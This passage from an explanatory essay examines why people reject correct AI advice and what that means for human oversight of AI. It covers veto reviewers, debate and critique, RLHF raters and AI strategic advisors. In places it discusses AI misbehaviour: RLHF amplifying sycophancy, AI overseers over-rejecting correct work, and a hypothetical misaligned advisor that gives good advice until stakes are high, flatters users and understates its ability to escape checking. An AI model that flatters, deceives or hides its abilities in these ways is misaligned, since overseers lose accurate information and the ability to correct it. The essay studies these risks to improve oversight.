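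Thirteen dismissals are too few to rule out a modest effect of the label. The radiologists may also have guessed which readings came from the AI, because it sometimes marked harmless calcium deposits or tissue that looked normal to experts.

Knowing whether the first reader was a human or an AI also helped radiologists correct its errors. They corrected 19.1% of them when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI, mainly because they removed its false alarms. Extra suspicion of AI therefore helped them more often than it hurt them, at least with an AI that raised more false alarms than the human readers did.

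### Telling threat from overconfidence and better information

None of these screening studies reports measuring professional identity threat. Warren and colleagues came closest, with a survey about trust. Of the 21 experts who answered, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it was unreliable in cases with earlier images. An expert who felt threatened might give that reason, but so would one who had noticed that the software could not use the earlier images.

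An expert may dismiss a correct AI flag because it threatens her standing, because she is overconfident in her own reading, or because she is using information the AI lacks. A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one part of the situation at a time. The table shows how each change should affect how many correct flags experts dismiss.

| Change | If identity threat is the cause | If overconfidence is the cause | If missing information is the cause |
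|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the AI's flags to a colleague who saw the same images | Fewer dismissed | No change | No change |
| Have experts settle other people's disagreements with the AI | Little change | Fewer dismissed | No change |
| Give the AI the earlier images and tell the experts | No change | No change | Fewer dismissed |
| Raise the threat to the profession beforehand | More dismissed | No change | No change |

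The first comparison works only if experts believe that both advisors had the same images. Otherwise, experts can also infer from the label "AI" that the advisor did not use the earlier mammograms, which is a sensible reason to discount its flags. Sossavi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving nobody earlier images, which makes their result more informative about bias but their study less like ordinary screening.

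Researchers can also measure overconfidence by asking experts, before they see the AI's verdict, how likely each woman is to have cancer. If 10% of the women to whom a radiologist gives a 2% chance turn out to have it, she is too sure of her negative readings. Warren and colleagues' experts were settling disagreements between other readers, so they had no earlier answer to defend, but they still dismissed many correct flags. Attachment to a first answer therefore can't be the whole explanation, although these experts may have been overconfident in the judgments they made while arbitrating.

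So far, the evidence from screening favors missing information and unconvincing flags over threatened identity as explanations for refusing correct advice. But it comes from one specialty and from a task that radiologists have long shared with other readers. A generalist physician may feel differently when MAI-DxO corrects her diagnosis, because diagnosis is central to how many doctors see themselves. Researchers could test this by running the same comparison of labels with physicians who have just committed to a diagnosis.

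Physicians who resisted only the AI might still be defending their profession rather than humankind. Researchers could test this in Britain, where radiographers read mammograms but are not doctors, by telling radiologists that the same flags came from a radiologist, a radiographer or an AI with identical track records. Radiologists who dismissed the radiographer's flags as often as the AI's would probably be protecting their profession. If they resisted only the AI's flags, a threat to human uniqueness would become a more plausible explanation, although they might also think AI was more likely to take their jobs.

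## What biased rejection does to human oversight of AI

A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag may harm one patient, but the same kind of error can do much wider harm when the person's job is to oversee AI. Companies and governments rely on people to catch AI's mistakes, and most ways of doing this involve someone accepting or refusing an AI's judgment. If a perceived threat to human uniqueness biases that decision, the harm depends on where the decision occurs in the oversight process.

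| Arrangement | What the person accepts or refuses | Likely result of refusing correct but unflattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer can veto an AI's recommendations | Each recommendation | Mistakes that the AI caught go ahead anyway |
| A judge checks AI work with help from AI critiques or debates | A critique, or one side's argument | Flawed work passes, or good work fails |
| Raters compare answers to train a model | One of two answers | The model learns to flatter |
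| Leaders consult AI advisors on strategy | The advisor's view of the situation | Leaders stick to failing plans and find it harder to agree with each other |

Everything in the last column is inference. Researchers have observed people refusing correct advice as reviewers and judges, and preferring agreeable answers as raters. But no study of these arrangements appears to have measured human uniqueness threat, and there are no experiments on leaders.

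### A reviewer with a veto

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own. The most demanding standard they describe requires good oversight to reduce the risks of human intervention as well as those of AI.

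American judges who use software to assess defendants show how an overseer can add errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that judges in several places often override recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates. They may do so because they fear public anger if someone they release commits a crime, rather than out of wounded pride. Some overrides also help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out relevant information that the algorithm did not use.

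How people oversee AI could also matter. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who were asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. This provides an independent check, but it also turns every disagreement into a contest between the person's answer and the AI's. If threat makes people refuse correct advice, it is likely to do so in these contests.

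### What a refusal costs

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations that contradict the reviewer, and 900 of them are right. Refusing a right one does 1 unit of harm, and accepting a wrong one does c units. Accepting everything then does 100c units of harm and refusing everything does 900, so the two policies are equally harmful when c is 9.

Now suppose she refuses a fixed share s of the recommendations, whether or not they are right. The cost is

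s × 900 + (1 − s) × 100c

This cost is a weighted average of the other two, so it can never be lower than both. A reviewer who rejects three in ten recommendations because the machine annoys her would do at least as well by always accepting or always rejecting, depending on c.

A more discerning reviewer refuses 5% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. She loses 45 units on the right ones she refuses and 40c on the wrong ones she accepts. She does better than someone who accepts everything when c is above 0.75, and better than someone who refuses everything when c is below about 21.

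| Total cost | c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 9 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 500 | 900 | 2,500 |
| Refuse everything | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Refuse 30%, right or wrong | 340 | 620 | 900 | 2,020 |
| Refuse 5% of right and 60% of wrong | 85 | 245 | 405 | 1,045 |

Human oversight therefore depends on discrimination, meaning how much more often the overseer refuses wrong advice than right advice. Breast-screening experts showed little discrimination in the difficult cases they arbitrated.

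Feeling threatened could worsen even a discerning reviewer's decisions. Suppose that, out of wounded pride, she also refuses one in five of the recommendations she would otherwise have accepted, whether right or wrong. At c = 5, her cost rises from 245 to 376. The extra refusals lower her cost only if c is above about 21, and at that point refusing everything would lower it further.

The value of c also depends on whether the bank's system or the reviewer raises the concern. When the system flags a flaw that the reviewer can't see, accepting a false alarm causes some delay, but refusing a correct warning lets a flaw into the payment software, so c is probably well below 1. When the system approves a change that she considers unsafe, wrongly accepting the approval lets a flaw in, and c is high. Whatever she feels about machines, she has good reason to overrule the system more readily in the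 second case.

### Judges who get help from AI

A veto does little good if the reviewer can't tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone. In one method, an AI critic points out possible flaws. In another, called debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right.

A judge who feels threatened by AI could dismiss its critique as she could any other advice. In a debate, she has to side with one of two AIs, so she can't defend human standing by refusing both. But she could still favor the side closer to her own opinion, or vote against the answer she knows the AI under review prefers.

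*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of simple forms of scalable oversight. Participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They answered each question, discussed it with a language model and then answered again. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

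Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, compared with 75% for the model alone. They moved toward the model's answer less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell its correct answers from its mistakes. But they lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct answers than they gained by catching its mistakes.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve reliably more than the other half's. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no reliable difference either.

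The second study gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and half also saw GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. The suggestions did not help, as the two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the AI's claims may have made people surer of its conclusion. Ten other people who did the research without AI were right 73% of the time, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 90%.

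People also accepted too much from the AI in an experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had little confidence, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when the AI was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

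A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. On 12.7% of all items, a majority of unassisted human raters was right where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong, and on another 15.5% the majority was wrong where Sonnet was right. Shi and colleagues call the first figure the opportunity for human correction and the second its risk.

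In a study by Shi and colleagues, when people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. A method in which Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions had a similar effect. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, human accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. The researchers did not assign people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

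The assistance apparently made people agree with the AI more without making them better at telling when it was right. Threat should instead make people reject more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. The two biases could partly cancel out, and a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could miss both.

Most of these participants were judging questions outside their own field, with little pride at stake. People with strong opinions on the topic may better represent judges who have something to defend. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims after AI debates. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with such beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its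 title, although some of its AI judges were told to take an assigned belief into account, which may have made them more stubborn. If people with firm opinions can learn from a debate between AIs, a motive to resist unwelcome answers doesn't have to defeat this kind of oversight, though opinions about COVID-19 are different from feelings about machines.

### AI overseers that reject correct work

Companies also use one language model to check another's work, and these AI overseers make some of the same mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half of the recommendations were correct. The other half broke one requirement, and the overseers could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much the recommending model appeared to have checked its work,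 from no explanation to a step-by-step account.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors on average, with or without an explanation. But they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations that came without an explanation and 60% of those that came with a detailed one. Qwen3-next-80B did worst. Its rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% without an explanation to 98% with a detailed one, while the rates for two Claude models changed much less. Qwen3-next-80B's confidence was also almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right.

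Chen and colleagues distinguish between how well an overseer can tell good work from bad and how much doubt it needs before it rejects something. The explanations left that ability roughly unchanged, but the overseer needed less doubt to reject work. In about 60% of the mistaken rejections, the overseer said it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labeling the reviews removed that complaint and reduced mistaken rejections, but three of the models still rejected more correct work as the explanations grew more detailed.

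Those rejections can do a lot of harm. Chen and colleagues calculated the total harm from wrong decisions on 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. If a missed error and a mistaken rejection are equally harmful, a detailed explanation raises the total from 202 units to 300. The explanation is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection.

None of these overseers had a human identity to defend, so over-rejection doesn't require wounded pride. A bank reviewer who rejects a correct, carefully documented recommendation may likewise have found more claims to doubt and asked for more proof. But Chen and colleagues tested no human overseers, so we don't know whether people react to such explanations in the same way.

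### Ratings that teach models to flatter

The reviewer's refusals affect only the bank and its customers, but a rater's can affect everyone who later uses the model being trained. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose between two answers at a time, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

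Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this process can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. In a simple case, every prompt contains a false belief, and an answer either agrees with it or corrects it. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability p, then

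odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^β

where β measures how strongly the developers train the model to score well. Suppose the model agrees with 20% of false beliefs before training, which is odds of 0.25, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. If β is 5, the odds rise to 1.9, and the model then agrees about 65% of the time. If raters preferred the correction, the same training would make the model more truthful.

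Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. For each of a set of questions that included a user's false belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers to these questions, the chosen answers became more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew, while on the remaining questions they became less sycophantic.

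These tests don't show why raters would favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like answers that spare the user's feelings, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. Those raters would also have the most pride at stake, so the conjecture could be right even if the bias came from a threat to self-image.

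People tend to prefer agreeable AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

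Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of a model that were told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, told to put agreement first, or given no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the agreement-first version 8.7%.

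About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on their emails. They rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Training a model on ratings like these could make it less accurate. But the policy questions had no correct answers, so these people were not refusing correct advice. They may have disliked the model's tone.

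*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a participant who discounted unwelcome advice. A chatbot told the participant that their machine-learning model was overfitting, meaning it had learned its training data too closely. The participant still thought overfitting might not be the problem and rated the chatbot as unreliable. The paper presents this as relying on the AI too little.

In all of these studies, the AI flattered or contradicted an individual. A rater who wanted to protect humankind's standing would object to different answers, such as a frank statement that AI diagnoses certain diseases better than doctors. Such ratings could teach models to understate their abilities, which would mislead overseers about what the models can do, though nobody appears to have tested this.

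Flattery could also make people worse at taking advice later. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes research in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and "better than average" after talking to agreeable models. Raters who reward flattery may therefore help produce users who overrate their own judgment and are harder to correct.

### Leaders who consult AI advisors

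When advice is strategic, mistakes matter more and are harder to recognize. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines governments and ordinary people consulting AI advisors that reason well and share methods for finding the truth. Goldhaber argues that if a runaway acceleration of AI development were really dangerous, the advisors would say so and humanity could coordinate to avoid it.

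Correct advice from an AI can help only if people accept it. Suppose ten governments will act on a correct warning only if all of them believe it. If each has an independent 90% chance of believing it, the chance that all ten do is 35%. If pride lowers each government's chance to 80%, the chance that all ten believe it falls to 11%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how a little extra reluctance in each government could make joint action much less likely.

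A leader also can't easily learn when to trust such an advisor. The bank's reviewer has a record of 200 settled disagreements, but a president may face only a few comparable crises and never find out what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Both of Morewedge's conditions for favoring human judgment, ambiguous criteria and a threatened identity, could apply here.

Refusing AI advice may also be wise. Goldhaber acknowledges that AI advisors could reinforce users' existing beliefs, reflect the interests of the companies that built them, or gradually take power from human decision-makers, and that checking their advice might be too hard. A leader who worries about losing control can believe an AI's warning and still make the decision herself, since a misaligned AI that shouldn't be given decisions may still provide accurate information.

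### Whether reluctance protects people

People who dislike taking advice from machines might be harder for a bad advisor to mislead. People often accept too much AI advice, and an AI's good record may not reveal its worst mistakes. A misaligned AI, with aims its users don't share, could give good advice until the stakes were high enough. Accepting the wrong recommendation could then be catastrophic. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, when c is above about 21, someone who refuses everything does better than even the discerning reviewer.

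Careful checking might also fail against such an AI. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, many of the participants who caught the model's mistakes did so by getting it to contradict itself. The researchers point out that this would probably not work against a competently deceptive model. A stubborn person who never took the AI's advice would be safe from its deception but would lose the benefit of its good advice.

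Human resistance has sometimes limited the harm from a flawed system. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a risk-assessment tool in Virginia would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it. The judges systematically departed from its recommendations, which reduced some of its potential harms, along with some of its benefits. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

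These examples support human discretion, but not refusing advice because the AI feels threatening. Discretion protects people only when the reasons for overruling a system are related to its errors. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that judges in Kentucky ignored a tool's recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so the tool ended up increasing racial disparities.

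The threat people feel to human uniqueness depends on how humanlike or superior a machine seems, which is a poor guide to whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Superiority threat may even make reviewers reject advice more when it is more likely to be correct, because the evidence that provokes the threat is evidence that the AI is usually right. If an AI is so dangerous that refusing all its recommendations would be best, the bank should stop using it for that decision rather than rely on reviewers to reject its advice out of resentment.

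A better defense of reluctance to accept AI advice is that feeling threatened might make people check it more carefully. But the people who did better after losing to a machine were those who did not feel threatened. Feeling threatened would improve oversight if it led reviewers to catch more of the system's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct warnings. No experiment appears to have tested this with advice.

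Even then, her pride would protect her mainly from machines that threatened it. A misaligned advisor seeking her approval could praise her judgment, play down its own ability and let her feel that each decision was her idea. Because she would have little reason to feel threatened, she would also have little reason to check its advice.

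## Ways to make correct but unwelcome advice easier to accept

An advisor that flatters people may get them to accept more of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. A remedy for biased refusal therefore has to help people tell right advice from wrong.

The reviewer in the earlier example gets 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, and refuses some out of wounded pride. One remedy might halve all her refusals, while another might remove only those that come from pride. The table is based on the assumption that accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as refusing a right one.

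| | Right advice accepted (of 900) | Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 684 | 32 | 376 |
| Halve all refusals | 792 | 66 | 438 |
| Remove only refusals out of pride | 855 | 40 | 245 |

Both remedies make her accept far more advice, so both would look successful in a study that recorded only acceptance. But halving all her refusals leaves the bank worse off than doing nothing. Most research on remedies measures acceptance, willingness or ratings, and only a few studies show how people handled wrong advice.

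### Describing the system more modestly

The easiest remedy is to change what people hear about the AI. Companies sometimes advertise their products as better than people. The startup Artisan AI, for example, promoted its AI worker Ava with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans."

The American Marketing Association's research summary *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* describes four experiments on this kind of message. Presenting AI as better than humans made people see it as more of a threat to humanity, think less of the brand, and feel more inclined to boycott it. People already anxious about AI reacted most strongly, while less anxious people were neutral.

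The researchers then added a message saying that the AI was not conscious and that its advantages were limited to particular tasks. This reduced the perceived threat and improved people's opinion of the product, even though the claim of superiority remained.

These experiments measured reactions to brands, not whether people accept or refuse advice. Someone who would boycott a company for boasting might still follow its software's warning about a flaw. The slogan about hiring also raises the prospect of job losses, so some of the reaction to such advertising may come from worry about losing work rather than from a threat to human uniqueness.

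The two halves of the reassurance should also work differently. The limits of the bank's system's ability bear on whether it is right about the code. Whether it is conscious does not, so that half can change only how the reviewer feels. It may not make her more comfortable, since people who heard De Freitas and colleagues' lecture on conscious robots felt more threatened but were also happier to shop among robots.

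The message also has to be true. The label "task-specific" is fair for software that only reads mammograms but misleading for a general model that writes code, analyzes data and proves theorems. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so a company that flatly denies its AI is conscious is claiming more than anyone knows. These claims will become harder to defend as systems grow more capable, and a reviewer who discovers that one of the bank's reassurances was false has a reason to doubt later ones.

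The people who feel most threatened by AI may also be the least likely to believe reassurance. *How AI-induced existential threats affect consumer skepticism toward corporate marketing communications* reports a survey and four experiments in hospitality and tourism, in which the feeling that AI threatens human existence made people more skeptical of what companies told them.

An honest alternative is to report how often the system has been right in each kind of work. The bank could tell its reviewer that the system was right in 150 of their 200 disagreements, but in only 6 of the 12 about login code. This involves no claim about humanity and stays accurate however general the system becomes. Unlike a slogan, it also shows her where to be careful.

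Another approach is to make the person feel more secure without changing the description. In self-affirmation exercises, people write about a value that matters to them, such as family or honesty, before they receive unwelcome information. The idea is that people who have just been reminded of their worth have less need to defend it. No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI advice. It might not help there even if it works elsewhere, because affirming a personal value does not restore the belief that humans are special. An experimenter could compare an exercise about personal values with one about what people value in humanity, and give both groups some wrong advice to test whether they had become better at judging advice or only more likely to accept it.

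### Letting people adjust the answer

The best-tested remedy gives people some control over the result. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a math test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own. Others could adjust the model's predictions a little if they chose to use them.

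In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. The table shows how many people in each set of experiments chose to use someone else's predictions.

| Whose predictions people could use | Could not adjust them | Could adjust them |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1: model | 32% | 76% |
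| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2: model | 47% | 70% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, supplementary study: model | 46% | 69% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, supplementary study: another person | 21% | 41% |
| Bohlen and colleagues: model | 51% | 74% |

A very small amount of control was enough for most people to choose the model. In Study 2, 71% chose it when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% chose it when they could adjust them by up to 2.

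In the supplementary study, which matters most for the threat hypothesis, the right to adjust predictions made people more willing to use them by about the same amount whether they came from another person or the model. People seem to want a say in any answer they will be judged by, so the fact that this remedy works is not evidence that they were defending humans against machines.

Letting people adjust the model's predictions made them more accurate mainly because it got them to use the model. In a third study, participants used one method for ten predictions, then chose a method for ten more. Those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.90 percentiles on average, and those who used its predictions unchanged were off by 18.20, a difference that could be due to chance. People who could change the predictions as much as they liked did worse (20.25), and those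 who made their own predictions without the model did worst (24.50). Participants chose their methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested more directly whether people correct the right things. They gave 292 participants in Switzerland the same task about American students. Participants chose between a model's predictions and another person's, knowing that both were equally accurate. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the prediction as it stood, and this rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it freely.

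Their final predictions got worse, however, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Participants changed 64% of the predictions that were roughly right but only 60% of those furthest from the truth, and they changed the latter by less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). They did this whether the prediction came from the model or a person.

Participants may not have been careless. Some students did much better or worse than anyone could have guessed from their profiles, and participants had no information that the model lacked. Someone who knew something the model didn't might make much better corrections. But the result shows that letting people adjust advice can make them more likely to accept it without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

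A narrow limit on how far people can adjust a tool's forecasts keeps the damage from their changes small if the tool is good. Suppose the bank's fraud analyst may move the tool's forecast by up to 5 payments, and always moves it by 5 in a random direction. If the tool's typical error is 10, her expected squared error rises from 100 to 125, far below the 400 she would get by ignoring the tool. But for the new kind of transfer, the tool's typical error is 40, so the same random changes give her an expected squared error of 1,625, compared with 400 on her own. Letting her make small changes can persuade her to accept a good tool's forecasts, but it can also lead her to rely on a bad tool whose errors the limit stops her from correcting.

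The bank's reviewer can't adjust a yes-or-no verdict by 2 percentiles. The nearest equivalent would be to let her decide how to fix a flaw the system has found, or how urgent it is. That might make the verdict feel more like her own, but the bank would need to test this, because participants in most of these experiments chose the model before they saw any of its predictions, so nobody had yet told them they were wrong.

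Showing people how the model works had less effect than giving them control. Some of Bohlen and colleagues' participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's predictions. They chose the model 63.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who saw no charts, and were not reliably more accurate. The researchers estimate that they would have needed at least 1,289 participants to detect effects this small. The charts also showed how the model worked in general, but not whether a particular prediction was good.

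### Asking for the person's own answer first

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's might become more attached to her own answer, or she might learn how hard the question is and appreciate the help. Five experiments in *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025), with 1,722 participants in total, offer some support for the second possibility.

The researchers chose dating and relationships because people especially wanted human advice on that subject. When the source was hidden, people rated ChatGPT's advice about a dating problem above advice from other online participants. People who were told that the advice came from ChatGPT rated it lower, and were less inclined to recommend following it, than people who were told that a person had written the same text.

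In the fourth experiment, all participants knew which advice was ChatGPT's. Half wrote and rated their own advice before reading ChatGPT's, and half did so afterwards. Those who wrote their own first rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice slightly higher (5.74 against 5.46, or 0.22 standard deviations), but their ratings of its effectiveness were not reliably higher. Those who read ChatGPT's advice before writing their own considered their own less authentic.

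When Osborne and Bailey told participants in the fifth experiment that a person had written ChatGPT's advice, the order made no reliable difference. This suggests that making an effort first may soften a bias against AI in particular, although the experiment may have been unable to detect a small effect. Dating advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so higher ratings don't show better judgment. Also, unlike the bank's system, which tells its reviewer that the reviewer's judgment is wrong, ChatGPT didn't tell participants that their own advice was wrong.

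A stronger argument for answering first is that it protects people from bad advice. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who saw the model's prediction before making their own ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see it. Being drawn toward the model's prediction helped them because the model was better than they were, but it would have hurt them if the model had been bad.

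In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. The support came either before or after people gave their own judgment. Incorrect support swayed them, especially when it came first.

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's advice is therefore a more promising way to help them judge when the advice is correct than letting them adjust it, because it gives them an independent opinion to compare with the AI's. Reviewers who answer first can still change their minds. The German radiologists who saw an alert only after judging a mammogram unsuspicious accepted about half of the alerts.

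Having a reviewer write down her verdict first could still backfire if she overrates herself. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) warns that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI. If she never learns how her verdicts turned out, she may only become surer of herself. The bank can avoid this by showing her how often her first answers were right, and how often the system was right when they disagreed.

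### Hiding who gave the advice

If the label "AI" puts people off, an organization could remove it. In a field experiment by Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, people judged answers to popular questions, some written by people and some by AI. Half of the participants knew who had written each answer. Overall, people preferred AI's answers, but much less so when they knew the source.

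Professionals who judge advice without labels may still be influenced by who they think wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice from AI and from experts. They could not tell which was which and, on the whole, preferred the AI's. Yet 93.55% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written, whatever its real source. This may not show a bias toward experts, because the clinicians had to guess the author and may have attributed the advice they already liked to an expert. Parshakov and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who learned the source.

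An AI label doesn't always lower people's opinion of the advice. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants read advice on societal and personal problems. They rated the advisors as less competent when they knew they were AI, but did not rate the advice lower. This is encouraging because it means people can think less of an advisor and still judge its advice fairly.

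Hiding the source of advice fails the test for remedies if knowing the source is useful. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, radiologists corrected more errors in a first reading when they knew whether it came from a human or an AI. The reviewer at the bank has even more to lose, because without knowing who flagged the code, she can't consider the system's track record or ask what information it lacked.

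Hiding the AI's role also raises legal objections. The EU's AI Act generally requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. For high-risk systems, the human overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, which is difficult if she doesn't know it is an AI. A user who finds out may also reasonably wonder what else the organization has hidden.

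A limited form of concealment avoids most of this. The bank could tell its reviewers that some reports come from the system and some from colleagues, hide each report's source while they form a first opinion, and reveal it before they decide. Comparing these first opinions with the final decisions would also show whether knowing the source made reviewers reject correct reports or helped them catch mistaken ones.

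### Answers that people can check for themselves

All these remedies try to change how a person responds to an advisor. If she can check the answer herself, she doesn't have to rely on the advisor.

The clearest example comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had guided theoretical computer science for nearly 30 years. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle about switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find a setting that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists. Each added switch doubles the number of possible settings, and the hypothesis said that the time needed to solve the puzzle must also grow exponentially, whatever the method.

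OpenAI checked the refutation with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Once a theorem and its proof are written in Lean's formal language, Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it. So even a mathematician who hates the idea of being outdone by AI, and gives its authority no weight, has to accept the theorem.

Accepting a proof is different from understanding it. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (roughly, "OpenAI used AI to refute a basic assumption that supported computer science for nearly 30 years"), reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the refuted hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, called the proof's first version completely unreadable. Both joined a team that rewrote it more clearly before publication, and a working group plans a version that people can read in full. The computer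 scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

Fortnow discussed the same distinction a month earlier on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026). A reader suggested that a proof settling whether P equals NP, the field's most famous open question, might be just a very long series of characters that Lean could check, with nothing surprising in it. Fortnow replied that the proof would be a long series of characters but would also have to be surprising, because the usual tools won't work.

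Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone accidentally stated the theorem only for puzzles with at most ten switches, Lean would accept a proof of something trivial. People still have to check the statement, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. That is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze) describes a release that lists its twelve main results in one file, so a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

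Most advice comes with no such check, because it isn't stated precisely and there are no agreed rules for deciding whether it is right. A fraud forecast can't be confirmed until the week is over. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis of cancer, but it is unpleasant and costs money, so doctors need advice on whether to do one. No test will ever show that an editor chose the wrong short story. An AI's explanation can't replace a check, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. Even when people are given an AI's top two answers to choose between, they can stay fixed on the first.

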